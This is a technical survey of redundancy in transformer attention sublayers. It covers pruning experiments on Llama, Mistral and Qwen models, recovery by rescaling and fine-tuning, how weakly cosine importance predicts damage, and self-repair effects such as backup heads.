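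Some other kinds of attention redundancy do increase with training. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) measured how well the hidden state entering an attention sublayer predicts the sublayer's output. By this measure, redundancy in a GPT-2 model rose from 0.52 after 10,000 training steps to 0.72 after 300,000. In the released GPT-2 models, it was highest in the middle layers, at 0.97 to 0.99, so it doesn't follow the depth pattern of small updates. Even a perfectly predictable update can also be large.

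*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether heads are linear functions of one another. In OLMo 2 checkpoints, this predictability was negligible at initialization and grew during pretraining, mostly between heads in the same layer. It could make a single head easy to replace, but it doesn't suppress the sublayer's output, because similar vectors from several heads add up to a longer update.

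### Redundancy before training

In the 2026 journal version of their study, He and colleagues report that attention redundancy is already evident in randomly initialized models. This is the strongest evidence against learned muting as the whole explanation. "Redundant" can only mean here that a sublayer's update is small, because an untrained model already predicts no better than chance and removing a sublayer can't make it perform worse.

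Attention updates should be small in such a model. Query and key weights are small and random at the start of training, and *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) describes the resulting attention patterns as remarkably uniform. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) simplifies attention at initialization to an average of the preceding vectors. This averaging shortens the attention update, while the MLP update, which involves no averaging, keeps its full length.

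*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) works out this baseline for even attention over all $n$ tokens. Let $\tilde q$ be the average squared entry of the vectors that attention reads, $\tilde p$ the average product of corresponding entries in two different tokens' vectors, and $\sigma^2$ the combined scale of the value and output matrices. The covariance between the updates at any two positions $a$ and $b$ is then

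$$\Sigma'_{ab} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{\tilde q}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\tilde p\right)$$

The formula gives the same result whether $a$ and $b$ are the same token or different ones, so every token receives the same vector, which is the shared shift $s$ from the Gate-Norm derivation. The derivation thus describes an untrained model fairly well, apart from the causal mask, even though such a model has not learned to suppress anything.

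He and colleagues attribute attention redundancy to sparse attention patterns, over-smoothed token embeddings and the low magnitude of attention outputs. Sparse attention can't explain the redundancy of untrained models if their attention is nearly even. Zhou and colleagues found over-smoothing but no concentration of attention on particular tokens in a randomly initialized 468-million-parameter model. Sparse attention also conflicts with Saikumar and Varghese's account, in which redundant sublayers spread their attention evenly. A head's attention can't be both sparse and even at the same token, although it might be sparse in some heads or layers and even in others.

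Over-smoothing fits both trained and untrained models better, but it limits the information in an update, not its length. Low output magnitude describes the finding more than it explains it, since the importance score partly reflects how short an update is. One plausible history still combines all three factors. Averaging keeps attention updates small at the start of training. Training then makes attention more selective, which would lengthen the updates, but many heads learn to select a sink with a short value vector, so their updates stay small. In that case, the importance score would stay constant even though the cause had changed from the architecture to learned behavior.

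### Separating learned muting from a by-product

To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need checkpoints from the first training step onward and the absolute lengths of the residual vectors, value vectors and attention updates in each layer. If deep updates are small only because the residual stream grows with depth, deep and early attention should write vectors of similar length throughout training. If training suppresses deep attention, the deep updates should become shorter, or at least grow less than the early ones. The measurements should also show whether the cause is smaller value and output weights, short value vectors at attention sinks, or averaging.

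Even a real decline could result from weight decay, which shrinks weights that receive little training signal, rather than from suppression. To separate these cases, researchers could train one model normally and another in which deep attention updates must keep a fixed length relative to the residual stream. If the second model has a higher loss, small updates serve a purpose, but if it does equally well, their size is incidental.

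ResFormer, a modified transformer by Zhou and colleagues, comes close to such an intervention. It adds the first layer's value vectors to those of later layers, so a later layer can't easily give the first token a very short value vector. Attention sinks became much weaker, and the simplest version lowered the validation loss of an 82-million-parameter model from 2.739 to 2.712. This suggests that models don't need strong sinks to predict well. But the added values also give later layers direct access to information about the original tokens, which could alone explain the lower loss.

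## What happens when attention sublayers are removed

If an attention sublayer makes only a small update, a trained model might work without it, and removing the sublayer tests this. He et al. run sample text through the intact model once, compute the cosine importance of every attention sublayer, and set the updates of the lowest-scoring ones to zero simultaneously. They then run benchmarks without retraining the model.

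On Mistral-7B, scoring the sublayers only once worked better than removing them one at a time and rescoring the rest after each removal, even though each removal changes the stream that later sublayers read. After eight removals, the one-shot version averaged 66.9% on four benchmarks and the iterative version 62.1%. He et al. call the two versions comparable, but that is true only for four removals (67.0% and 66.5%). Later scores in the iterative version come from an already damaged model, which may make them less reliable.

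### Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks

He and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and BoolQ. Its average score fell only from 68.2% to 68.1% when they removed 8 of its 40 attention sublayers. The average fell to 61.9% when they removed 8 MLPs instead, and to 60.7% when they removed 8 whole blocks. Guessing would average 37.5%, so removing the MLPs eliminated about a fifth of the model's lead over chance. The difference is larger in Mistral-7B, whose average fell from 70.3% to 69.8% without 8 attention sublayers and to 53.4% without 8 MLPs.

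The table shows how the same method performs when it removes more attention sublayers. The averages cover eight benchmarks for the Llama 2 models and four for the Llama 3 models.

| Model | Attention sublayers | Intact | About 40% removed | Half removed | About 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 68.2% | 66.1% | 64.9% | – |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 73.9% | 73.8% | 71.5% | 66.9% |
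| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 67.6% | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 75.1% | 75.2% | 73.3% | 71.0% |

All four models lose about two points or less when roughly 40% of their attention sublayers are removed. Beyond that, Llama-3-8B breaks down abruptly. Removing 16 of its 32 attention sublayers lowers its MMLU score from 65.5% to 38.2%, a loss of two-thirds of its lead over guessing. With 20 removed, it scores 23.0%, no better than chance. Llama-3-70B's average falls by only 1.8 points when half of its attention sublayers are removed. He and colleagues highlight this result, along with a 43.4% gain in speed, in the 2026 version of their study.

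The breaking point therefore doesn't occur at a fixed share of removed sublayers. It doesn't occur at a fixed number of remaining sublayers either, since Llama-3-8B loses 1.8 points with 20 attention sublayers left and Llama-3-70B loses 4.1 points with 32 left.

Other groups, using different ways of choosing sublayers, have also found that removing attention does less damage than removing MLPs. Tyukin and colleagues skipped the last third of the attention sublayers in Llama-2-13B without scoring them, and the model's average on four benchmarks fell from 58.5% to 56.8%. Skipping the last third of the MLPs instead lowered it to 48.2%. *FinerCut* (2024) describes a search that removes whichever sublayers affect the model's output least. When it removed a quarter of all sublayers, most were attention, including every attention sublayer from 40 to 70 in Llama-3-70B and from 18 to 28 in Llama-3-8B.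 The preference for removing deep attention therefore does not come only from the cosine score. The preference was weaker in Mixtral-8x7B, which replaces each MLP with several alternatives and sends each token through only some of them.

Saikumar and Varghese removed 16 of the 40 attention sublayers from LLaMA-13B and Llama-2-13B and report average losses of no more than 1.5 points across seven benchmarks. The losses were similar whether they chose the sublayers by cosine importance or by Gate-Norm, their score based on query and key weights. Differences this small can depend on a single benchmark. When they removed 8 sublayers by cosine importance, LLaMA-13B's average fell by 1.2 points, and 1.0 of those points came from RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has only 277 questions, and the model's score on it recovered almost completely when 16 sublayers were removed.

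Qwen 3 models tolerate removal less well. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) removed up to 16 attention sublayers from five models, again chosen by cosine importance. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy.

| Model | Attention sublayers | Intact | 8 removed | 12 removed | 16 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 76.3% | 74.2% | 71.5% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 81.5% | 80.6% | 78.1% | 56.4% |
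| Mistral 7B | 32 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 36 | 80.5% | 73.5% | 63.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 36 | 83.5% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 57.6% |

With 12 attention sublayers removed, both Qwen models lose at least 17 points and the others lose less than 5, even though 12 is a smaller share of the sublayers in the Qwen models. Importance scores in the Qwen models also show no clear decline with depth, and only the first attention sublayer stands out. This matches the finding by Csordás and colleagues that later layers of Qwen 3 models keep contributing to the residual stream. In this small sample, the model families whose deep layers make small updates to the residual stream also tend to be the ones that lose little when attention sublayers are removed.

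### Losses that average accuracy conceals

In the experiment by Tyukin and colleagues, a higher score on one of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, partly offset the average loss on the other three. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Llama-2-13B's score on it rose from 36.9% to 40.1% without the last third of the attention sublayers. This is unlikely to be a real improvement, since skipping the last third of the whole layers raised the score further, to 45.3%, while ruining the HellaSwag score. On the other three benchmarks, removing attention lowered scores by an average of 3.4 points, twice the loss in the overall average.

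Removing a single attention sublayer can also greatly change accuracy on individual tasks. When Tropeano and colleagues removed only the lowest-scoring attention sublayer from Llama-2 7B, its accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews in the Rotten Tomatoes dataset rose from 62.3% to 78.0%, so at least 167 of the 1,066 answers changed. The same step in Mistral 7B lowered accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes from 85.8% to 77.7% but raised it on SST-2, another set of film reviews, from 68.9% to 79.0%.

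The two datasets use different prompts, so one plausible explanation is that the removal shifted the balance between the two answer words, which would help with one prompt and hurt with the other. The attention sublayer with the smallest cosine importance therefore had some effect on the model's output. However, adding the same vector at every token could also shift the balance between two answers, so these results are not evidence of token mixing.

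Tropeano and colleagues also measured calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They sorted answers into ten bins by confidence, then calculated the calibration error by averaging each bin's gap between average confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. In the Llama and Mistral models, this error generally grew as they removed more attention sublayers, sometimes while accuracy stayed nearly the same. In the Qwen models, it shrank on sentiment tasks, possibly because confidence and accuracy fell together.

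A model can also reach the same answers in a different way. With 8 attention sublayers removed, Llama-2 7B answered 76.5% of BoolQ questions correctly, down from 77.7%. But when Tropeano and colleagues deleted the tokens that seemed most influential, the model's confidence fell by only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.28 in the intact model. Its answers depended less on those tokens, or its confidence was lower to begin with, which Tropeano and colleagues mention as a possibility because the measure is itself a difference in confidence.

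Perplexity is more sensitive than multiple-choice accuracy to the removal of attention sublayers. Saikumar and Varghese found that removing 16 attention sublayers from LLaMA-13B by cosine importance raises its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.1 to 8.6, while accuracy falls by less than 1.5 points. This rise means the model gives the correct next token about 41% less probability, as a geometric mean over the text. If Gate-Norm selects the 16 sublayers instead, perplexity rises to 6.9 and the probability falls by 26%.

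Multiple-choice accuracy and perplexity can disagree because a multiple-choice question requires only that the right answer score higher than a few alternatives. A model can become much less certain at every token and still rank the answers correctly. Perplexity is computed over every token in the text, including names, numbers and repeated phrases, some of which the model could predict only by retrieving earlier tokens. However, an overall rise in perplexity isn't enough to determine whether these tokens account for it.

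### Random removal as a control

If attention sublayers were redundant in general, it would hardly matter which ones were removed. Saikumar and Varghese tested this by removing sublayers at random. The table compares the resulting perplexity on WikiText-2 with the perplexity after removal by cosine importance. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B with further training on conversations.

| Removed | LLaMA-3.1-8B, by cosine | LLaMA-3.1-8B, random | Vicuna-13B, by cosine | Vicuna-13B, random |
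|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| 7 | 7.4 | 14.6 | 6.2 | 67 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 55 | 6.4 | 588 |
| 13 | 16.5 | 99 | 7.5 | 595 |

He et al. obtained a similar result for accuracy. The intact Mistral-7B averages 67.0% on four benchmarks, where guessing would yield about 31%. Removing 12 attention sublayers chosen by cosine importance lowers the average to 64.8%, while removing 12 chosen at random lowers it to 39.4% and eliminates more than three-quarters of the model's lead over guessing. The model clearly depends on attention as a whole, and only particular sublayers are redundant.

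The random control is weaker evidence about differences among the deep sublayers, because it removes sublayers from the whole network. A run that removes 10 of 32 attention sublayers at random has a 31% chance of removing the first. Saikumar and Varghese average three runs, so there is a 68% chance that at least one of them removes it. One run with a perplexity of 1,000 would raise the average of three above 300. A few essential early sublayers could therefore cause most of the damage in the random columns.

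Another comparison by He and colleagues suggests that position explains most of the difference. They removed attention sublayers from Mistral-7B in reverse order, starting from the last. With 8 removed, the average was 66.9%, the same as for removal by cosine importance. Removal by cosine importance did better only with 12 removed, when reverse order gave 61.5%. A stricter control would choose sublayers at random from only the deeper half of the network.

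### Harmless one at a time, harmful together

In Saikumar and Varghese's figures for LLaMA-3.1-8B, each further removal raises the loss more when more attention sublayers are already gone. Going from one removed sublayer to four raises the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by about 0.024 per sublayer, while going from ten to thirteen raises it by about 0.17 per sublayer, about seven times as much.

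This acceleration may occur partly because the procedure removes the lowest-scoring sublayers first, leaving those that matter more individually for later. To measure how much of it comes from removing the sublayers together, researchers could remove each of the 13 alone, add up the increases in loss and compare the total with the increase from removing all 13 at once.

We can expect the joint increase to be larger for several reasons, one of which is that sublayers can duplicate each other's work. For example, attention in blocks 20 and 24 might copy the same name to the current position, where an MLP in block 28 needs it. Removing either attention sublayer leaves one copy, so each looks redundant when tested alone, but removing both deprives the MLP of the name. Tests of single removals would therefore miss that the model needs the token mixing these sublayers perform.

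Accuracy also has a threshold, since an answer is correct only while it scores higher than every alternative. If the right answer leads the best alternative by 1.0 and each removal reduces the lead by 0.15, the model still answers correctly after six removals and fails after the seventh. The effects add up in this example, but accuracy would stay flat and then collapse if many questions had similar leads. Such thresholds could partly explain the sudden fall in Llama-3-8B's accuracy between 12 and 16 removals.

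In addition, each removal changes the later updates, so errors can build up from one sublayer to the next.

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) accounts for such dependencies by scoring each layer with its Shapley value, the average change in performance when the layer is added to every possible combination of the others. In the backup example, removing either attention sublayer from the full model changes nothing, so both would score zero in single-removal tests, but each would have a Shapley value of half the benefit they provide together. Since 32 layers have more than four billion combinations, the method trains a small network to predict the model's performance with any given set of layers.

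Which layers can be removed may also depend on the objective used to choose them. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two objectives for choosing which blocks to remove, across seven search algorithms and three model families. The two objectives led to qualitatively different selections, which suggests that no single ranking of layers is right for every purpose.

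### The constant part of an update

Removal takes away more than the information that attention moves. The update at token $t$ can be split into an average over many texts and a remainder that depends on the particular text:

$$u_t = \mu + \delta_t$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) applies this decomposition to attention heads. Setting a head's output to zero removes both parts, while mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, removes only $\delta_t$.

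Removing the constant $\mu$ does not reduce token mixing, but later layers were trained with $\mu$ in the residual stream, and their weights are adapted to it. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can therefore give later components inputs unlike those they normally receive. Suppose a deep attention sublayer adds a constant vector of length 7 and a varying vector of length 4 at right angles to it. Zeroing the sublayer removes an update of length about 8. Adding back the constant vector, which requires no information from other tokens, would cut the error by about half, to length 4.

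Replacing a head's output with its average can test something different from setting it to zero. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports a small experiment on a model that learns number sequences. Replacing the outputs of its first-layer heads with their averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so those outputs depended little on the input. Zeroing such a head could still badly hurt the model's performance if the head adds a large constant.

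When Tyukin and colleagues skipped the last third of the MLPs in Llama-2-13B, the model scored 53.4% on MMLU. When they kept the final MLP and skipped the rest of that third, the score fell to 20.4%, which is below chance. Keeping the final MLP presumably hurt because its input had changed too much. When they skipped attention sublayers instead, the average over four benchmarks was 56.8% whether or not they kept the final one.

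The result of zeroing is therefore easier to interpret when performance holds than when it drops. If a model performs as well as before, it needed neither the constant nor the varying part of the update for that test. If it performs worse, the cause could be lost information, a missing constant or both. When Llama-3-8B collapses without 16 attention sublayers, benchmark scores alone don't show how much token mixing it has lost. Replacing those 16 updates with their averages would help separate the causes.

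In *A Deeper Look at Depth Pruning of LLMs* (2024), Siddiqui and colleagues applied this kind of replacement to whole blocks, replacing each removed block with the average of its updates. This avoided losses for the initial blocks and improved MMLU scores by up to 5 points compared with plain removal. It matched or outperformed a small linear adapter trained in the block's place. Because these blocks include MLPs, the result doesn't show how large the constant part of deep attention updates is.

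### Restoring the length of the stream

Removal also changes the magnitude of the residual stream. *Prune & Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that every block of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B increases this magnitude, with an early block increasing it by more than 70%. When a block is removed, the magnitude is therefore too small when the stream reaches the next block.

When removing attention sublayers shortens the residual stream, later updates are too large relative to it, because pre-norm keeps them at their usual length. For example, if the stream has length 100 instead of 120, an update of length 12 is 12% as long as the stream instead of 10%.

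Chen and colleagues correct this by multiplying the stream by one number, $\alpha$, the average ratio of the size of the removed block's output to the size of its input. They build $\alpha$ into the weights by scaling the embedding and the output matrices of all earlier sublayers, so the correction adds no time when the model runs. Their full method also chooses the blocks one at a time and corrects the model after each removal.

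Removing 5 of the 32 blocks in Llama-3-8B, chosen by block influence, raises average perplexity on three text collections from 8.5 to 28.7. The full method raises it to only 14.6. The scalar adds no information about the text, so any performance it recovers cannot have been lost through reduced token mixing. We can't tell how much the scalar recovers by itself, because the full method also chooses blocks after each correction, which can lead to a better selection.

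These results are for whole blocks, and removing attention alone could leave a much smaller gap. If a deep attention update is 8% as long as the residual stream and perpendicular to it, removing the update shortens the stream by 0.3%. If its cosine with the stream is 0.5, removing it shortens the stream by about 4%. Ignoring the MLPs, removing eighteen such updates would leave the stream 6% too short in the first case and less than half its proper length in the second. The shift toward positive cosines in deep layers could therefore make length a problem even when each update is small.

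Liu and Liu apply a related correction to attention. In their models, each token in the top layers receives only its own value vector. These models performed considerably better with a scale factor for each layer than without one, so part of the drop in performance came from updates of the wrong size.

A single factor treats all dimensions of the stream alike, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, found that about 0.5% of the dimensions (20 of the 4,096 in Llama-2-7B) change far more than the rest across the removed blocks. They fit a scale and a constant for each of these dimensions. Across four models, this improved perplexity by 41% on average when the removed blocks were consecutive, but by only 3.6% when an earlier method had chosen scattered blocks by their effect on perplexity. That method may already avoid the blocks whose removal causes the largest mismatch.

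### Recovery through fine-tuning

Brief training can repair much more severe damage. Saikumar and Varghese removed 20 attention sublayers from three models, then trained them for 2,000 steps with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices alongside them. The table gives the models' perplexity on WikiText-2 when the removed sublayers were chosen by cosine importance.

| Model | Attention sublayers | Intact | 20 removed | After LoRA |
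|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 32 | 6.8 | 225 | 11.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 40 | 6.0 | 25.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 6.3 |

Removing the sublayers selected by Gate-Norm raised Vicuna-7B's perplexity to 321, and training then lowered it to 12.0. Training reversed about 85% of the increase in loss per token in Vicuna-7B and 77% in Llama-2-13B for the sublayers selected by cosine importance.

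Such a quick recovery suggests that most of the damage was a mismatch between the remaining parts rather than a permanent loss of ability. But it doesn't show that the removed sublayers moved little information. Saikumar and Varghese attached the trainable matrices to the attention projections, so the remaining attention sublayers could have learned to move information that the removed ones had moved.

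The recovery may also be overstated, because the models were trained on WikiText-2, which also supplied the test text. Some of the improvement could come from adapting to the style of Wikipedia articles. Training the intact models the same way would give a fairer baseline, and testing the repaired models on other text would show whether the recovery extends beyond WikiText-2.

### Speed and memory

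The practical gains are largest for long texts. With inputs and outputs of 2,048 tokens each, He and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B ran 1.13 times as fast without 8 attention sublayers and 1.40 times as fast without 20. Removing 8 MLPs made it only 1.08 times as fast. Removing 8 whole blocks made it 1.24 times as fast but reduced accuracy much more.

Attention takes up much of the running time even for short inputs. Tyukin and colleagues timed Llama-2-7B on inputs of 50 tokens and found that skipping a third of the attention sublayers cut the running time by 21%, while skipping a third of the MLPs cut it by 7%.

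For Mistral-7B with a batch of 64 texts, removing 12 of 32 attention sublayers reduces the key-value cache from 16 GB to 10 GB. He et al. also tested removal together with 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. In Llama-2-13B with 8 attention sublayers removed, quantization lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks only from 66.2% to 65.9%, so users can combine the two savings.

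## How well small updates predict the damage from removal

Researchers who remove attention sublayers by cosine importance assume that a small update has little effect on the prediction. Hinostroza and colleagues tested this assumption on whole blocks and found that cosine importance predicts the damage from removal poorly. That damage can also understate what a sublayer does, because later layers sometimes compensate for its absence.

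### A small change that decides the answer

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that removing the block with the lowest importance score can take accuracy from perfect to zero. They construct a transformer in which this block makes a small change that a later block amplifies. The other blocks make large changes in directions that don't affect the output, which raises their scores.

The simplest case has three blocks and a residual stream with three dimensions. The output layer ignores the third dimension and picks answer A if the value in the first is larger than the value in the second, and B if it is smaller. The correct answer is always A. The table shows how the stream changes for one choice of numbers.

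| Step | Intact stream | Cosine importance | Stream without block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | – | (0, 1, 0) |
| Block 1 adds 10 to the third dimension | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 | (0, 1, 10) |
| Block 2 adds 1 to the first dimension | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 | – |
| Block 3 adds ten times the first dimension to itself and subtracts 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 | (0, 1, 0) |

Block 2 turns the stream by less than six degrees, but removing it leaves block 3 with nothing to amplify and changes the model's output from A to B. Block 1 has the highest importance, but without it the stream ends at (11, 1, −10) and the output is still A.

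Hinostroza and colleagues add that the proof still holds with normalization, because the learned parameters can undo its effect. This is true for RMSNorm but not for layer normalization, which also subtracts the mean. Removing block 2 changes that mean, so block 3 would receive about 0.5 in the first dimension instead of 0, amplify it and still produce answer A. The proof is easy to repair by giving every dimension a copy with the opposite sign, which keeps the mean at zero.

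The theorem is not about attention, since every attention sublayer in its construction has an output projection of zero and the MLPs make all the changes. In the general version, the embedding already contains the correct answer.

An attention sublayer could still behave like block 2, even without a later block to amplify its update. Suppose a residual stream of length 100 favors the wrong name by 1 logit (logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities). A deep attention sublayer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5 that favors the right name, in a direction where the output layer's weights give 0.4 logits per unit of length. The update contributes 2 logits, so the right name leads by 1, but the sublayer's cosine importance is only 0.001. Another sublayer could add a vector of length 30 in a direction to which the output layer gives no weight, and it would score 0.042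 without affecting the prediction.

### Tests on Pythia, Mistral and OLMo

To see how far trained models resemble the construction, Hinostroza and colleagues removed single blocks from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets, including web text, code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The correlation between a block's cosine importance and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The negative values mean that removing blocks with larger updates tends to reduce accuracy more. Cosine importance accounts for about 21% of the variation in accuracy change in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

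The clearest failure of prediction is OLMo's block 16, which has low importance even though removing it lowers accuracy by 66% on average. In Pythia's deep layers, blocks 17 to 31 all look nearly irrelevant by cosine importance on every dataset tested, but removing some of them greatly reduces accuracy.

The cosine scores also cannot predict how damage differs between tasks, because they stay nearly the same across datasets while the damage varies much more. Removing OLMo's block 14 cuts accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct and by about 1% on CodeAlpaca. Removing Mistral's block 23 raises accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct and lowers it by about 6% on CodeAlpaca.

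However, the correlations probably understate how useful the score is. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two blocks because these are obviously important and behave as outliers. Updates tend to be large at both ends of a network, so including those blocks would probably strengthen the correlation. The calculation also pools all ten datasets. If every removal does more damage on one dataset than on another, that difference weakens the correlation even when cosine importance orders the blocks correctly within each dataset.

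Exact agreement between rankings is a strict test. Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the 28 remaining blocks by cosine importance and by actual damage, and the two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases, only slightly better than the 96.4% expected from a random order. But a score that placed every block one rank too high or too low would be wrong in 100% of cases and still be an excellent guide to the damage. Also, if removing any one of ten blocks changes accuracy by less than a point, their order by actual damage is mostly noise.

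Hinostroza and colleagues therefore also counted substantial errors separately, and these occurred in 53.6% of cases. This is a fairer criterion, but a random order would also place some blocks near their true rank, so the figure should be compared with the rate of substantial errors in a random order.

All these tests remove attention and the MLP together, so OLMo's block 16 may matter only because of its MLP. A score for attention alone may predict damage better than a block score does, because cancellation between the two sublayers does not affect it.

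### Scoring a block by lost accuracy

Hinostroza and colleagues propose measuring the damage directly. If $A$ is the intact model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without block $l$ and $g$ the accuracy of guessing, the block's relevance is

$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - g,\; 0)}{A - g}$$

Relevance is the fraction of the model's advantage over chance that it loses when the block is removed. A relevance of 1 means the model dropped to chance, and a negative value means it improved. The formula makes sense only if the intact model beats chance. It works just as well for an attention sublayer.

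The accuracy score's main drawback is computing time, because it requires a separate run for each block. Removing a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B's blocks, recomputing the scores after each removal, took 4.6 hours on average with the accuracy score and less than 9 minutes with cosine importance. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of LLaMA-3-70B would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two H100 GPUs, depending on the dataset.

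Recomputing the scores after each removal is essential because a block's relevance depends on which other blocks remain. In Mistral, block 17 went from moderately to highly relevant on MathInstruct as later blocks were removed. Removing the eight blocks with the lowest initial relevance left an accuracy of 22%, whereas rescoring after each removal selected different blocks and left 44%.

The accuracy score also depends heavily on the data used to compute it. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B's blocks and tested the model on eight benchmarks. When they scored the blocks on web text from C4, the model averaged 50.2% with the accuracy score and 59.7% with cosine importance. When they used a mixture of training questions from the eight benchmarks, the averages were 65.0% and 60.1%. Cosine importance ignores how the model uses an update, but this makes it less likely to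 favor one task at the expense of the others.

### Why a weak predictor beats random removal

Despite the weak correlations, cosine importance works far better than chance for choosing what to remove. The table gives LLaMA-3-8B's average accuracy on the same eight benchmarks after Hinostroza and colleagues removed 8 of its 32 blocks. They used each benchmark's own training questions both to compute the scores and to fine-tune the damaged models. The intact model averages 70.0% without fine-tuning, and guessing would average about 34%.

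| Blocks chosen by | After removal | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 67.5% | 73.2% |
| Cosine importance | 59.5% | 72.6% |
| Random choice | 37.5% | 62.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the model keeps about 70% of its lead over guessing if cosine importance selects the blocks, and about 9% if the choice is random. Fine-tuning nearly closes the gap between the two scores, so most of the extra damage from cosine-guided removal was easy to repair. (The fine-tuned results are slightly too high, because the best training epoch was selected on the test questions.)

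The first two and last two blocks help reconcile this result with the weak correlations, which exclude them. A random choice of 8 blocks out of 32 has a 70% chance of including at least one of these four. A score that ranks a few essential blocks correctly can therefore avoid most disastrous removals, even if it ranks the rest badly.

Score-guided removal of attention sublayers also beats random removal, but in Mistral-7B it did no better than removing the last 8. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the late attention sublayer with the smallest update matters least.

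Methods that select blocks by the damage their removal causes also remove earlier blocks. Wang and colleagues report that on LLaMA2-7B, an existing method based on cosine similarity removes blocks 23 to 29, while another based on perplexity removes blocks 10, 11, 14, 15, 23, 24 and 27. The two selections share only three blocks, partly because the cosine method is designed to remove a single run of neighboring blocks.

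In *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024), skipping the attention sublayers in the top layers often did little harm on questions about capital cities, reading comprehension and news articles, but it always reduced performance on arithmetic exercises to chance. The paper suggests that the model needs attention even in the top layers when every token in the problem affects the answer. The experiment shows that the damage from removing the same sublayers depends heavily on the task, but because it skips several at once, it cannot identify a single small update that is decisive.

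### When later layers hide the damage

The damage from removing a sublayer understates its role if other components compensate for its absence, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention sublayer at the last token with its output on a different prompt. This removes the relevant information but still leaves a normal kind of vector.

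They then compared two measures of how much replacing a sublayer's output changes the logit of the model's original answer. The direct effect is the change if every later component keeps its original output, and the total effect is the change if later components respond normally. If the direct effect is a drop of 1 logit but the total effect is a drop of only 0.3, later components have restored 0.7.

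In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later components made up for about 70% of the loss. In one example, replacing the output of attention sublayer 18 made sublayer 20 contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the cause.

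Late MLPs also responded to the removal of attention. In the intact model, they often lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lower it less when attention no longer supports that token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

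If a later attention sublayer compensates for the removed one, the model still moves the information between tokens, but in a later layer. If an MLP instead subtracts less, nothing replaces the missing information, and the model keeps its answer because other components have already written support for it. McGrath and colleagues found that MLPs account for more of the response to removal in deeper layers, and for almost all of it at layer 23 of 32. Self-repair after removing deep attention may therefore mean mainly that the removed sublayer was adding support for an answer that the residual stream already favored.

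### Backups, standing opposition and rescaling

The best-known example of a backup involves single attention heads in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary". Three heads copy this name to the last position. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name's lead over the other is 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads lowers it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

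Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model, including the effect of removing one component, can be identical for a dormant backup and a component that does nothing. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, and check whether it grows. This method ranks a true backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead caused similar damage but did not reveal the backups.

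Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a component disappears. They weakened the signal in a few neurons that carry about half of the evidence for a true-or-false judgment, and measured how much later units contributed at each strength $\lambda$, where 1 is the intact signal and 0 is none:

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later units in four models, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Those 52 units counteract the signal in the intact model, and they counteract it less when removal weakens it.

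This explanation is compatible with dormant backups. If $a = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, a unit contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is removed, even though its response is a straight line.

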